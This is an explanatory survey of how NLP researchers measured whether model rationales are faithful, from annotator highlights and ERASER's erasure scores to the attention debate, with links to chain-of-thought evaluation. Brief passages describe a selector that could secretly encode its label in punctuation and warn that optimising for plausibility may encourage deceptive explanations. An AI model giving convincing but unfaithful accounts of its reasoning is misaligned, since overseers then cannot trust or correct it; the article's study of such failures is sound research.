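# Rationale Faithfulness Metrics Before Large Language Models, and What Chain-of-Thought Evaluation Took from Them

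## What rationales were and how models produced them

In natural language processing, a rationale is the set of reasons offered for a model's answer. A model that classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, for instance, may also mark the phrases that support its verdict. Between about 2016 and 2023, researchers built tests of whether a rationale is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. A rationale can be plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, without being faithful. Most of these tests came before today's large language models, but people who evaluate the reasoning those models write out before answering have adopted much of the older work.

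Extractive rationales, one of the two main forms, consist of words or sentences selected from the model's input. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) asked people to highlight the words in film reviews that would lead someone to see or avoid the film. Their sample highlights included "the romance was enchanting" for a favourable review and "don't go see this movie" for an unfavourable one.

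A free-text rationale, or natural language explanation, is one or more sentences in the writer's own words. The standard examples come from natural language inference, where a system decides how two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, relate. The premise may entail the hypothesis (if the premise is true, so is the hypothesis), contradict it, or do neither (labeled "neutral"). One example in *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) has the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed." The label is contradiction, and the rationale is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

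Highlighting "holds a stick" and "empty-handed" would point to the right words but leave out the link between them. For some tasks, that link is most of the explanation. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) uses the question "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?", whose correct answer is "have fun". Nothing in the question mentions that eating with friends is enjoyable, so highlighting its words can't supply that step. A person wrote it out instead: "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

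### Why researchers collected rationales

Researchers first collected rationales to save labour. Training a text classifier takes many labelled examples, and a label doesn't show which of the several hundred words in a review justify it. Zaidan and colleagues reasoned that annotators who had read a review already knew which words those were and could highlight them. They made a copy of each review with a highlighted passage masked out, and required the classifier to be less confident in the label for the copy than for the original. For a favourable review, the added constraint was w · x − w · v ≥ μ, where x is the original as a list of word features, v the masked copy, w the classifier's weights and μ a margin. With their largest training set, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Three of the four annotators they timed took roughly twice as long to mark reasons as well as a label as they took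 to label alone.

The same study found an early sign that human rationales vary by annotator and so are not a fixed standard. One annotator marked about 5 passages per review and another about 11, and in a few cases two people highlighted overlapping words to support opposite verdicts.

By 2018 researchers worried less about the cost of labels than about what models learned from them. Camburu and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguished documents on Christianity from documents on atheism with 94% accuracy, partly by using words in the message headers such as "Posting" and "Re". In natural language inference, a model that saw only the hypothesis could pick the right label 67% of the time, because certain words went with certain labels. Explanations seemed harder to get right from such cues. When Camburu and colleagues trained a network on hypotheses alone, it got 66 of the first 100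 test labels right, but fewer than 7 of the explanations. They collected explanations so that models could learn from them and also justify their decisions to users in full sentences.

In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) also sought to improve accuracy, this time on questions that require everyday knowledge. Their annotators saw each question with its correct answer and explained why that answer was the most appropriate. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed the field in *Teach Me to Explain* and counted 65 datasets of explanations. They identified three uses for them: as extra data to improve a model at its task, as examples that teach a model to explain itself, and as a reference for judging the explanations it writes.

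In e-SNLI and in the questions of Rajani and colleagues, people saw the correct label and explained it. Their explanations therefore show how a person would justify the right answer, not what a given model relied on. A model that has learned to write similar explanations may still decide on other grounds.

### The datasets

The e-SNLI, CoS-E and ComVE datasets recur in the literature on faithfulness tests. e-SNLI adds explanations to the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, and Rajani and colleagues collected CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations). *SemEval-2020 Task 4* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes the public competition that ComVE comes from. ComVE pairs sentences such as "John put a turkey into a fridge" and "John put an elephant into the fridge", and the system must pick the one that defies common sense.

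DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled ERASER (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning), a benchmark for extractive rationales, from seven existing datasets. Two of these, e-SNLI and CoS-E, also contain free-text explanations, but ERASER uses only their highlighted words.

| Dataset | Task | Size | In ERASER? |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Decide whether a premise entails, contradicts or is neutral towards a hypothesis | about 569,000 sentence pairs | yes |
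| CoS-E | Choose the answer to a commonsense question | 8,560 questions with three options (version 1.0); 10,962 with five (version 1.11) | yes, 10,917 questions |
| ComVE | Pick the sentence that defies common sense | 11,997 pairs | no |
| Movie Reviews | Label a review favourable or unfavourable | 2,000 reviews | yes |
| FEVER | Decide whether a source text supports or refutes a claim | 110,190 claims | yes |
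| MultiRC | Judge whether a candidate answer to a question about a passage is true | 32,091 question–answer pairs | yes |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia article | 10,661 questions | yes |
| Evidence Inference | Decide whether a medical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome | 9,889 prompts | yes |

The texts range in average length from 28 tokens (words or pieces of words) for a CoS-E question to about 4,800 for a trial report in Evidence Inference. The share of text marked also varies, depending on what annotators had to do. Annotators of the original film reviews marked enough to support the verdict, which came to between 7% and 9% of the text. DeYoung and colleagues then hired people to mark all the supporting evidence in some of the reviews, and the share rose to 19%.

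### From scores added afterwards to rationales built in

The simplest way to get an extractive rationale is to apply an explanation method after the classifier has answered, without changing the classifier. The method scores each word's importance, and the highest-scoring words serve as the rationale. In the ERASER experiments, the classifier was usually built on BERT, a neural network pretrained on large amounts of text that researchers then adapt to a particular task.

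DeYoung and colleagues compared three sources of scores. Attention scores are the weights the network assigns to the words when it combines them into a single representation. Gradient scores measure how strongly the model's output would respond to a tiny change in the numbers that represent a word. LIME, a method from 2016, runs the model many times on altered copies of the text, fits a simple model to the results, and uses that simple model's weights as the scores. LIME needs only the original model's outputs, while attention and gradients require access to its internals. With all three, the classifier has read the whole text and may have used any of it, so whether it relied on the highlighted words still has to be tested.

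A select-then-predict model, or pipeline, is designed to base its answer on its rationale. One part produces the rationale, and another answers from it without seeing the rest of the input. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola built an influential version for beer reviews in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), using reviews in which drinkers had rated appearance, smell and other aspects separately. For a five-star appearance rating, the model should select words like "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

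Nobody told their model which words to choose. The two parts trained together on the ratings alone, and for each review the training procedure tried to keep down a cost with three terms:

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (number of words selected) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and unselected words)

The first term forces the selection to carry enough information to predict the rating. The second keeps it short, and the third favours whole phrases over scattered words. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much brevity and continuity count. Because each word is either selected or not, gradients can't be computed through the choice in the usual way, so the training procedure samples selections at random and makes those with low loss more likely. In about 1,000 of the reviews, people had labelled which sentence discussed which aspect. Of the words that the model selected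 for appearance, 96% fell in the right sentences, against 81% for a model that used attention weights and 38% for an older linear classifier. This is good agreement with the human labels, but whether the design also guarantees faithfulness is disputed.

Researchers can also train the selector and predictor separately. In the pipelines that DeYoung and colleagues tested, the selector first learned from human-marked passages, and the predictor then learned to answer from passages alone.

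A self-rationalizing model uses one network to produce both the answer and the rationale. According to Wiegreffe and colleagues, this was the most common approach to free-text rationales. Their models, like many of the period, used T5, a pretrained network that takes text as input and produces text as output. A single T5 model had half the parameters of a two-part pipeline and performed the task better. But nothing in the design ties the rationale to the answer. A large enough network could learn to label correctly and to write good explanations as two unrelated skills.

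### Explaining before the answer or after it

A model that writes free-text rationales can produce the explanation before or after the answer, a choice that highlighting mostly does not raise. Rajani and colleagues trained a language model both ways. In the mode they called reasoning, the model continued from the question, its answer options, and the words "commonsense says". In the mode they called rationalization, the prompt already contained the answer, followed by "because". They said that rationalizations cannot count as commonsense reasoning, since the model is given the answer, but may make the model easier to understand.

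In their main system, which worked in the reasoning mode, one model wrote the explanation, and a BERT classifier then received the question, the explanation and the answer options. The system reached 72.6% accuracy on the development questions of CoS-E version 1.0, compared with 63.8% for BERT without explanations.

Camburu and colleagues had compared the two orders a year earlier and found a trade-off. When their network chose the label first and began the explanation with it, it was right on 83.96% of test pairs, practically the same as without explanations. When it explained first and a second network chose the label from the explanation alone, accuracy fell to just under 82%, but the explanations were better. On the first 100 test examples, about 35% of the label-first model's explanations were correct, compared with 64% for the best explain-first model. The comparison is slightly uneven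 because they tuned the label-first model for its labels and the explain-first models for their explanations, and they graded only a small sample by hand.

Camburu and colleagues found it more natural to think of the explanation before the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues found this odd, since a model can hardly explain an answer it has not settled on and must already be predicting one implicitly. Both views have some merit. Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is a person", which explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park". It explains equally well why the same premise contradicts "There is no person in the park". A second model that receives the explanation without the premise and hypothesis therefore cannot determine which label is correct.

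*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang et al., 2020) sorted these options into four designs, which *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu et al., 2023) later reused. In the designs' names, "Re" stands for reasoning and "Ra" for rationalizing. "MT" (multi-task) means one model learns both to answer and to explain, while "ST" (serial-task) means separate models do the two jobs and one passes the explanation to the other.

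| Design | How the explanation arises | How the answer arises | First used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Re | The shared model writes it from the input | The same model answers from the input | Hase and colleagues |
| MT-Ra | The shared model writes it from the input and its own answer | The same model answers from the input | Camburu and colleagues |
| ST-Re | A first model writes it from the input | A second model answers from the input and the explanation | Rajani and colleagues |
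| ST-Ra | A first model writes one explanation for every possible answer | A second model scores each answer together with its explanation, and the best score wins | Hase and colleagues |

In the MT designs, the explanation text cannot affect the answer. Their only connection is that the same network produced both. In the ST designs, the answering model receives both the first model's explanation and the original input, so it can ignore the explanation. This separates ST-Re from a strict pipeline such as the explain-first system of Camburu and colleagues, in which the second network receives only the explanation.

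### Chain of thought

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. If asked how long a 90-kilometre drive takes at 60 kilometres an hour, a model might first write that 90 divided by 60 is 1.5, and then answer an hour and a half. Large language models do this when a prompt asks them to work step by step, and many newer ones are trained to do it without being asked. In the terms above, a chain of thought is a free-text rationale in the reasoning mode, and its closest predecessor is ST-Re.

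Unlike most earlier free-text rationales, a chain of thought becomes part of the model's input before it answers. A language model produces text one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the preceding text, including the model's own output. ST-Re needed two models to base an answer on a generated rationale, and MT-Ra could not do so because its explanation came after the answer. With chain of thought, an evaluator can cut the reasoning short or alter a step, give the changed text back to the same model, and see whether the answer changes. But the input still includes the question, so the model may answer from the question alone, without using the reasoning.

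## Deciding whether to measure faithfulness or plausibility

An evaluator must first decide whether to test a rationale's faithfulness or its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, called for separate tests of the two. The distinction is older than their paper, and they trace talk of "faithful" explanations back to 1985. But they found researchers using a confusing mix of other names for the two properties, such as persuasiveness, fidelity and trustworthiness. Many researchers never named the property they were testing, and some conflated the two.

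Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. Suppose the explanation cites past offences, but the model relied mainly on the defendant's postcode. The judge might be suspicious of a clumsy explanation but not of a convincing one, so they think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. For the classifier that used words such as "Posting" to separate Christian from atheist documents, a faithful rationale would highlight those words, and readers would not find it convincing.

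Work on language models' errors also uses "faithfulness" in an unrelated sense, often to mean that the output sticks to what the user supplied. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), many researchers confuse this sense with faithfulness to the model's own decision process.

### Measuring plausibility

The usual way to measure the plausibility of an extractive rationale is to compare it with one that people marked. Token F1 does this word by word. If M is the set of words the model marked and H the set that people marked, then:

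precision = |M ∩ H| / |M|

recall = |M ∩ H| / |H|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the review "the plot drags but the romance was enchanting and the ending moved me", a person might mark "the romance was enchanting" and "the ending moved me", eight words in all, while a model marks "romance was enchanting" and "moved". All four of the model's words are among the person's eight, so precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and token F1 is 0.67.

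Intersection-over-union (IOU) F1 compares whole passages instead. The IOU of two passages is the number of words they share divided by the number of words that appear in either. DeYoung and colleagues count a model's passage as a match if its IOU with some human passage exceeds 0.5. In the example, "romance was enchanting" shares three of four words with the person's passage (0.75) and matches, but "moved" shares one of four (0.25) and does not. One of the model's two passages and one of the person's two match, so precision, recall and IOU F1 are all 0.5.

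Some methods give every word a score instead of marking a fixed set. For these, DeYoung and colleagues use the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). The evaluator lowers a threshold step by step, selects every word that scores above it, and records precision and recall each time. Suppose a person marks "utterly charming" in "an utterly charming little film", and a model ranks the words in the order charming, film, utterly, little, an. Recall reaches 0.5 with the first word, at a precision of 1, and 1 with the third, at a precision of 0.67. The area, summed in steps, is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67 ≈ 0.83. If the model had ranked both marked words first, the area would be 1.

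Human highlights vary by annotator, which limits what we can conclude from a high or low plausibility score. When DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority or with the existing highlights, the average token F1 ranged from 0.62 on BoolQ to 0.87 on FEVER, though the FEVER figure comes from only 24 documents.

Free-text rationales need a different comparison. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a human reference:

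BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Here pₙ is the share of the text's n-word sequences that the reference also contains, and b is a penalty for texts shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "a woman is a person" and the model writes "a woman is not a person". Five of its six words match, and so do three of its five word pairs. With N = 2 and no length penalty, BLEU is √(5/6 × 3/5) ≈ 0.71, a high score for a sentence that contradicts the reference. The usual version, with N = 4, gives zero because no four-word sequence matches, but it could also give zero to a good explanation in different words.

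Evaluators can avoid the wording problem by asking people for ratings. The rubric in *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) lets raters mark a justification as bad if they find its evidence implausible, but does not require them to determine whether that evidence is true. The paper also raises the concern that treating plausibility as a mark of good explanations may encourage deception.

One method can be more plausible than another but less faithful, so measuring one property doesn't replace measuring the other. In the ERASER results on film reviews, attention scores agreed better with human highlights than LIME's did (AUPRC 0.42 against 0.28), but LIME did better on comprehensiveness, the fall in the model's confidence when the highlighted words are removed (0.19 against 0.13). An evaluator who looked only at agreement with people would have picked the less faithful method, at least by the comprehensiveness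 score. The two properties can also rise and fall together. LIME scored higher on both measures on FEVER and e-SNLI. In the comparison of language models on medical questions in *LExT* (2025), Llama and Gemma scored well on both plausibility and faithfulness, while Phi 3.5 and Meditron scored poorly on both.

### Keeping human opinion out of a faithfulness test

Jacovi and Goldberg drew up guidelines to keep plausibility from influencing tests of faithfulness. They advise evaluators to name the property they are testing and not to ask people to judge the quality of an explanation. People can judge whether an explanation sounds right, but anyone who could tell whether it matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

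They also rule out gold labels, the human-provided answers and highlights that serve as a reference. Evaluators need to understand wrong answers as much as right ones, and human highlights show what a model should have used, which may differ from what it did use. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*. They trained a BERT model on multiple-choice questions about a passage, then replaced every question with an empty string. The model kept its original answer 64.0% of the time, and in most of those cases its confidence fell by less than 0.1. A person would surely mark words in the question as important, but a faithful explanation of many of this model's answers would give them little weight and so score badly. Ju and colleagues still see some value in agreement with people. If a method never saw human highlights and still reproduces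 them, the match may well come from the model's own reasoning, though a mismatch is no evidence that the explanation is wrong.

Jacovi and Goldberg also tell evaluators not to trust claims that a design is "inherently interpretable", and to test rationales from such designs like any others. This advice would rule out the approach of DeYoung and colleagues, who had treated models that answer only from a selected passage as faithful by construction and reported only their agreement with people.

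The remaining rule is that user performance should not be used to measure faithfulness. Researchers who build systems to assist human decisions often judge explanations by whether people make better decisions with them. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they tend to accept the right answers and doubt the wrong ones. Their decisions improve even though the highlights don't show how the model reached its answers.

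Suppose a model labels reviews favourable or unfavourable and is right 80% of the time, and an explanation system highlights words when the model is right and commas when it is wrong. A user who accepts the answers with highlighted words and reverses the others will be right 100% of the time. But the highlights have nothing to do with the model's decision, so they can't help anyone find out why it erred. This system is extreme, since it requires knowing which answers are wrong. Still, Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any correlation between how good explanations look and how often the model is right will help users, whether or not the explanations are faithful. A method that produced neater highlights when the model was confident might be enough to help them.

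### Three assumptions behind the tests

Without human judgement, an evaluator has to infer the model's reasoning from its behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests for this relied on one or more of three assumptions, often without stating them.

| Assumption | What it states | What then counts against an explanation method | Tests that rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model assumption | Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason the same way | It gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions | Training a second model that imitates the first; checking whether a simple stand-in model, or a person reading the explanation, reproduces the model's decisions |
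| Prediction assumption | On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar | It gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs | Changing the input slightly and checking that the explanation stays stable |
| Linearity assumption | Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently | The words it scores highest can go without changing the decision | Erasure, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency |

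Having a person reproduce the model's decisions is consistent with the rule against human judgement. The person predicts what the model will do and the evaluator checks the prediction against the model's output, so nobody rates the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg set out the assumptions without endorsing them, and each is false as a general statement. One program can sum the whole numbers from 1 to n by adding them in turn, and another by multiplying n by n + 1 and halving the result. They always give the same answer, so the model assumption would wrongly treat their reasoning as identical. In "not bad", neither word contributes independently to the favourable meaning, so the linearity assumption fails for one of the most common constructions in reviews.

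The prediction assumption fails less obviously. Ju and colleagues discuss an attack that replaced fewer than 10% of a text's words on average, without changing the meaning or the model's answer. Two explanation methods, LIME and integrated gradients (a relative of the gradient scores described earlier), then ranked the words quite differently, and the attack's designers concluded that the methods were fragile. Ju and colleagues object that the model's reasoning may have changed too. Neural networks can react very differently to texts that people consider equivalent, and an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the reasoning stayed the same. With two possible labels, even a model that reasoned at random would give the same answer half the time. If the reasoning did change, a faithful explanation should change too.

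A failed test can mean that the explanation is unfaithful or that the assumption doesn't hold for this model and input. An evaluator who reports the result needs to say why unfaithfulness is more likely.

### The dispute over attention

The best-known argument about these assumptions was over attention weights, which many researchers had used as explanations. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that faithful weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that different weights should produce different predictions. They tested this on recurrent networks, which read text word by word, so each word's internal representation also carries information about its neighbours.

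The agreement, measured with Kendall's τ, was weak. A τ of 0 means that two rankings are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. On IMDb film reviews, attention weights had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with the effect of removing one word at a time. For a simpler network that handled each word separately, the τ with gradients rose to about 0.65.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights in each trained network and kept everything else fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the prediction. For each text, they also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the prediction within 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights concentrated on "waste", from "what a waste of time", while the substitute weights concentrated on "was". The model's output was 0.01 both times. They argued that the two words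 can't both be mainly responsible, so it's misleading to show a reader either set of weights as the reason for the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the substitutions. The network learned its attention weights together with its other parts, so weights chosen by an outside search don't belong to any trained model. The search also had great freedom, because it started afresh for each review and the contributions of the 179 words in an average IMDb review can be combined into a single number in many ways. They added that an explanation need not be the only possible one.

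They therefore trained complete rival models. For each text, the training cost was

cost = (difference from the original model's prediction) − λ × (difference from its attention weights)

where λ sets how strongly training rewards the rival for attending elsewhere. The rival had to do this with one set of parameters for the whole dataset. Such rivals did exist. On IMDb, one classified as well as the original (an F1 of 0.906 on the labels, against 0.902) with clearly different attention. But for a given change in the weights, predictions moved more than Jain and Wallace's separate searches had suggested.

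Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the attention weights carried useful information about the words. They fixed the weights in a simple network that processed each word without its neighbours. On IMDb, the network scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights for all words and 0.700 with weights from a rival model trained to diverge further from the original. On one medical dataset, though, the rival's weights worked as well as the original's.

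Jacovi and Goldberg classify Jain and Wallace's substitutions as an application of the prediction assumption and say that Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the model assumption. The choice changes how much evidence is needed to reject attention as a faithful explanation. Under the prediction assumption, one text where two different heat-maps give the same output is enough, while the model assumption requires the critic to produce a working model. Wiegreffe and Pinter did this often enough to warn anyone who hoped that attention gives the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a decision. They didn't think it undermined work that used attention to offer plausible explanations, since a second plausible explanation doesn't make the first one implausible.

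Their experiments also show that some datasets are poor tests of whether attention explains a model's decisions. On a set of news articles, fixing all attention weights to be equal reduced F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960. When a model does almost as well with equal weights, shuffling its learned weights can't reveal much.

Caution about attention has lasted into work on large language models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) covers cases where a model is told not to produce a particular word. The share of attention on that word in the instruction was about the same when the model disobeyed (0.011) as when it obeyed (0.012). The paper treats attention as a signal of how information is routed, not as direct evidence of what information the model used.

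### Should faithfulness be a matter of degree?

Jacovi and Goldberg expected disputes of this kind to keep ending with a counter-example, because researchers treated faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is much simpler than the computation it describes, so different computations must sometimes share one explanation, and for some inputs the explanation will differ from what the model did. They concluded that a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, and called for a scale for judging when a method is faithful enough to be useful. A method might be more faithful for some models and tasks than for others, or for some kinds of input within a task.

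Jain and Wallace's attention experiments give one reason to score faithfulness separately for each model and task. Their results varied with the type of network and with the label. For discharge summaries that mention diabetes, changing the attention usually did change the prediction, perhaps because a few telltale words determined it. The general claim that attention is not faithful leaves out this variation.

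The argument from simplicity shows only that an explanation must leave things out, which does not make it wrong. "The model would have answered differently without the word 'waste'" omits nearly everything about the computation and may still be exactly true. A claim this narrow can be given a yes-or-no test. A heat-map is harder to test this way because what it implies about the model is vague.

A scale also needs a trustworthy measure. If erasure gives the wrong result because two words work together, averaging over a thousand texts makes the number more precise but doesn't correct the error. An average may also be of little use to the judge in the recidivism example, who needs to know whether the explanation for this defendant is right. Jacovi and Goldberg recognized part of this problem and wanted scores for individual inputs as well as for tasks, but they left the formal definition to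 others. The graded view has lasted, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts it while also requiring that a check be capable of refuting the explanation, because otherwise a high score means nothing.

### Faithful explanations that still mislead

Later the same year, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, called the requirement of faithfulness itself "vague and incomplete". They were discussing select-then-predict models, whose selections count as faithful rationales by the usual standard. The selector in such a model could learn to encode its own prediction in the text it selects, for instance by selecting commas for one label and full stops for the other. The predictor would then answer from the punctuation. The answer would still come from the selected text, but the reader would be badly misled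 about how the model reached it.

Jacovi and Goldberg's diagnosis draws on social science. When people explain behaviour, they describe a chain of causes and attribute intentions to whoever acted, and they do the same with models. Someone who sees a highlighted passage may assume that the model picked out a fair summary and then decided, or that it decided first and then looked for supporting evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation aligned if the model's actual behaviour fits the intention that people read into it. They wanted explanations to be both faithful and aligned, and argued against calling highlights "rationales" because the word suggests a human motive that the model may not have.

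Jacovi and Goldberg argue that alignment differs from plausibility, even though it also depends on what people expect. Plausibility concerns whether people find the model's decision convincing, while alignment concerns whether they correctly understand the steps that led to it. An aligned explanation can therefore show a user that the model reasoned badly. Jacovi and Goldberg regard pursuing plausibility as an ethical problem, because a system that aims to persuade has a different goal from a user who wants to understand. Testing alignment still requires evidence about what people take an explanation to mean, and the earlier guidelines don't say how to collect it.

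The most recent challenge, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), extends this point to the metrics by proving that common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, suppose a classifier's confidence that a review is unfavourable is 0.1, plus 0.5 if the text contains "awful" or "dreadful" (or both), plus 0.3 if it contains "overlong". For a review with all three words, confidence is 0.9. Keeping only "awful" leaves 0.6 and keeping only "overlong" leaves 0.4, so "awful" is the better rationale if a rationale should be enough to support the answer. But if a rationale should be something the answer depended on, "overlong" is better, because removing it lowers confidence to 0.6, while removing "awful" changes nothing as long as "dreadful" remains.

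Shanklin and colleagues conclude that neither measure is a flawed version of the other. A highlighted word can mean "this was enough" or "this was needed", and requiring explanations to be accurate doesn't settle which it means. The evaluator has to choose based on what the explanation is for. Their example is United States credit law, which requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons. One purpose is to discourage discrimination, so the reasons must be those that actually drove the decision. Another is to help applicants correct errors or improve their applications, which affects how the stated reasons should be interpreted. Their argument covers importance scores and selected rationales, and they leave open whether it extends to other forms of explanation.

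When a large language model writes an explanation, it may be unclear what the explanation should be faithful to. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) distinguishes two uses. If the model explains another system's decision, its explanation should match that system's logic. If it explains a subject on its own, the explanation should match the source evidence, regardless of the model's internal computation. A chain of thought fits neither use neatly, because the same model writes the reasoning and gives the answer. An evaluator who wants to know whether the reasoning led to the answer has to test it against the model's behaviour.

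## Scoring highlighted words by erasing them

If a model relied on certain words, it should become less sure of its answer when those words are erased. DeYoung and colleagues built two scores on this idea for their ERASER benchmark, and evaluators still use both. Evaluators can compute them without human judgement by running the classifier again on edited copies of the text.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

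The evaluator starts with a trained classifier, a text and a rationale that consists of words from the text, and then takes four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the full text. Record the class it predicts and the probability it gives that class.
2. Delete the rationale, run the classifier on what remains, and record the probability of that same class.
3. Run the classifier on the rationale alone and record the probability of that same class.
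4. Subtract the results of steps 2 and 3 from the probability in step 1.

If x is the text, r the rationale and p the probability of the class that the classifier predicted for the full text, then:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

In an invented example, a classifier labels the review "the plot drags but the romance was enchanting and the ending moved me" favourable, with a probability of 0.90. An explanation method marks "the romance was enchanting" and "the ending moved me". Deleting those eight words leaves "the plot drags but and", and the probability of "favourable" falls to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. On the eight words alone the probability is 0.84, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06. Most of the classifier's confidence therefore depended on the marked words, and the rest of the review added little.

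Both scores are drops in probability, but a good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, since the probability should fall when the words that mattered are deleted but not when everything else is. The name "sufficiency" is easy to misread, because a sufficiency of 0.60 means the rationale was far from sufficient.

A rationale that covers the whole text gets an ideal result on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Keeping it changes nothing, so sufficiency is 0, and deleting it removes the entire input. The scores are therefore only informative for short rationales, and a fair comparison of two methods needs rationales of the same length. Comprehensiveness also can't exceed the original probability, so a classifier that gave its answer a probability of 0.55 can score at most 0.55. A lower score for one classifier than for another may therefore only mean that it was less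 confident.

### Where the two scores came from

Comprehensiveness goes back to the "contrast examples" of Zaidan and colleagues, who copied film reviews, deleted the passages a person had highlighted, and compared the copies with the originals during training. DeYoung and colleagues made the comparison during testing instead, and deleted the words that an explanation method had marked for the classifier.

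Zaidan and colleagues had already tried both kinds of erasure on their training data. An ordinary classifier trained on reviews without the highlighted passages did significantly worse on intact test reviews than one trained on whole reviews. A classifier trained only on the highlighted passages did worse still. So the highlights held much of the usable evidence, but the remaining text also held a good deal. These experiments measured how much information the human highlights carried about the correct label, but did not test what any particular classifier had used.

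Abedin, Ng and Khan (2011), in *Learning Cause Identifiers from Annotator Rationales*, later trained classifiers on full documents together with rationale-only texts, which they called "residue examples". The documents were reports of aviation safety incidents, each of which could have several of 14 causes, such as fatigue or bad weather. Adding residue examples to the training data raised the classifier's F-score from 42.2 to 49.0, while contrast examples raised it only to 43.2. The F-score improved because the classifier found more of the true causes (recall rose from 36.2% to 72.8%), though it also raised more false alarms.

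Abedin and colleagues required the classifier to be less sure of a residue example than of the full report. This amounts to training for a sufficiency score above zero, which is a fault under ERASER. They did so because their annotators had not marked every relevant passage, so the rest of the report still contained evidence. A person's highlights can leave out evidence without being wrong, but omissions are harder to excuse in a highlight that is presented as containing the model's reasons.

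The names of the two scores come from Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, who set three conditions for the rationales of select-then-predict models. With X as the text, R as the rationale, Rᶜ as the leftover words and Y as the correct label, the conditions are:

- Sufficiency: p(Y | R) = p(Y | X). The rationale predicts the label as well as the full text does.
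- Comprehensiveness: H(Y | Rᶜ) ≥ H(Y | R) + h. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and h is a constant. Someone who has read only the leftover words must be more uncertain about the label, by at least h, than someone who has read only the rationale.
- Compactness: the rationale stays below a set number of words and a set number of switches between selected and unselected words.

Yu and colleagues included compactness because the full text would otherwise satisfy the sufficiency condition trivially. They added comprehensiveness mainly to rule out selectors that encode the label, like the one that selects commas for one label and full stops for the other. A coded rationale can be short and predict the label perfectly, but it leaves all the real evidence in the unselected text. To enforce comprehensiveness, they trained a third network, the complement predictor, to predict the label from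 the unselected words, and trained the selector to make it fail.

ERASER kept the first two conditions of Yu and colleagues, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but changed what they measure. Yu and colleagues defined them by the correct label and trained separate networks from the start to read either the rationale or the remaining text. DeYoung and colleagues, who introduced ERASER, measure them against the classifier's own prediction, without retraining the classifier. This takes little compute and tests the model the evaluator wants to explain. However, a classifier trained on whole texts then has to judge fragments, which is the source of the main objections to erasure.

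### Turning word scores into a rationale

The formulas assume a fixed set of marked words, but attention, gradients and LIME give every word a score. DeYoung and colleagues built the rationale from the k tokens with the highest scores. They set k for each dataset to the average length of its human rationales, which is about 7 tokens for a commonsense question in CoS-E and about 70 for a film review. The erasure score then measures how much the prediction changes when the classifier loses as many words as people typically needed to justify the label.

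This choice makes the faithfulness test depend on human highlights again, though only on their length. A classifier may rely on far fewer words than a person would mark, or on many more. If it depends on two words and k is 70, a method that ranks those words 60th and 61st gets the same score as one that ranks them first and second.

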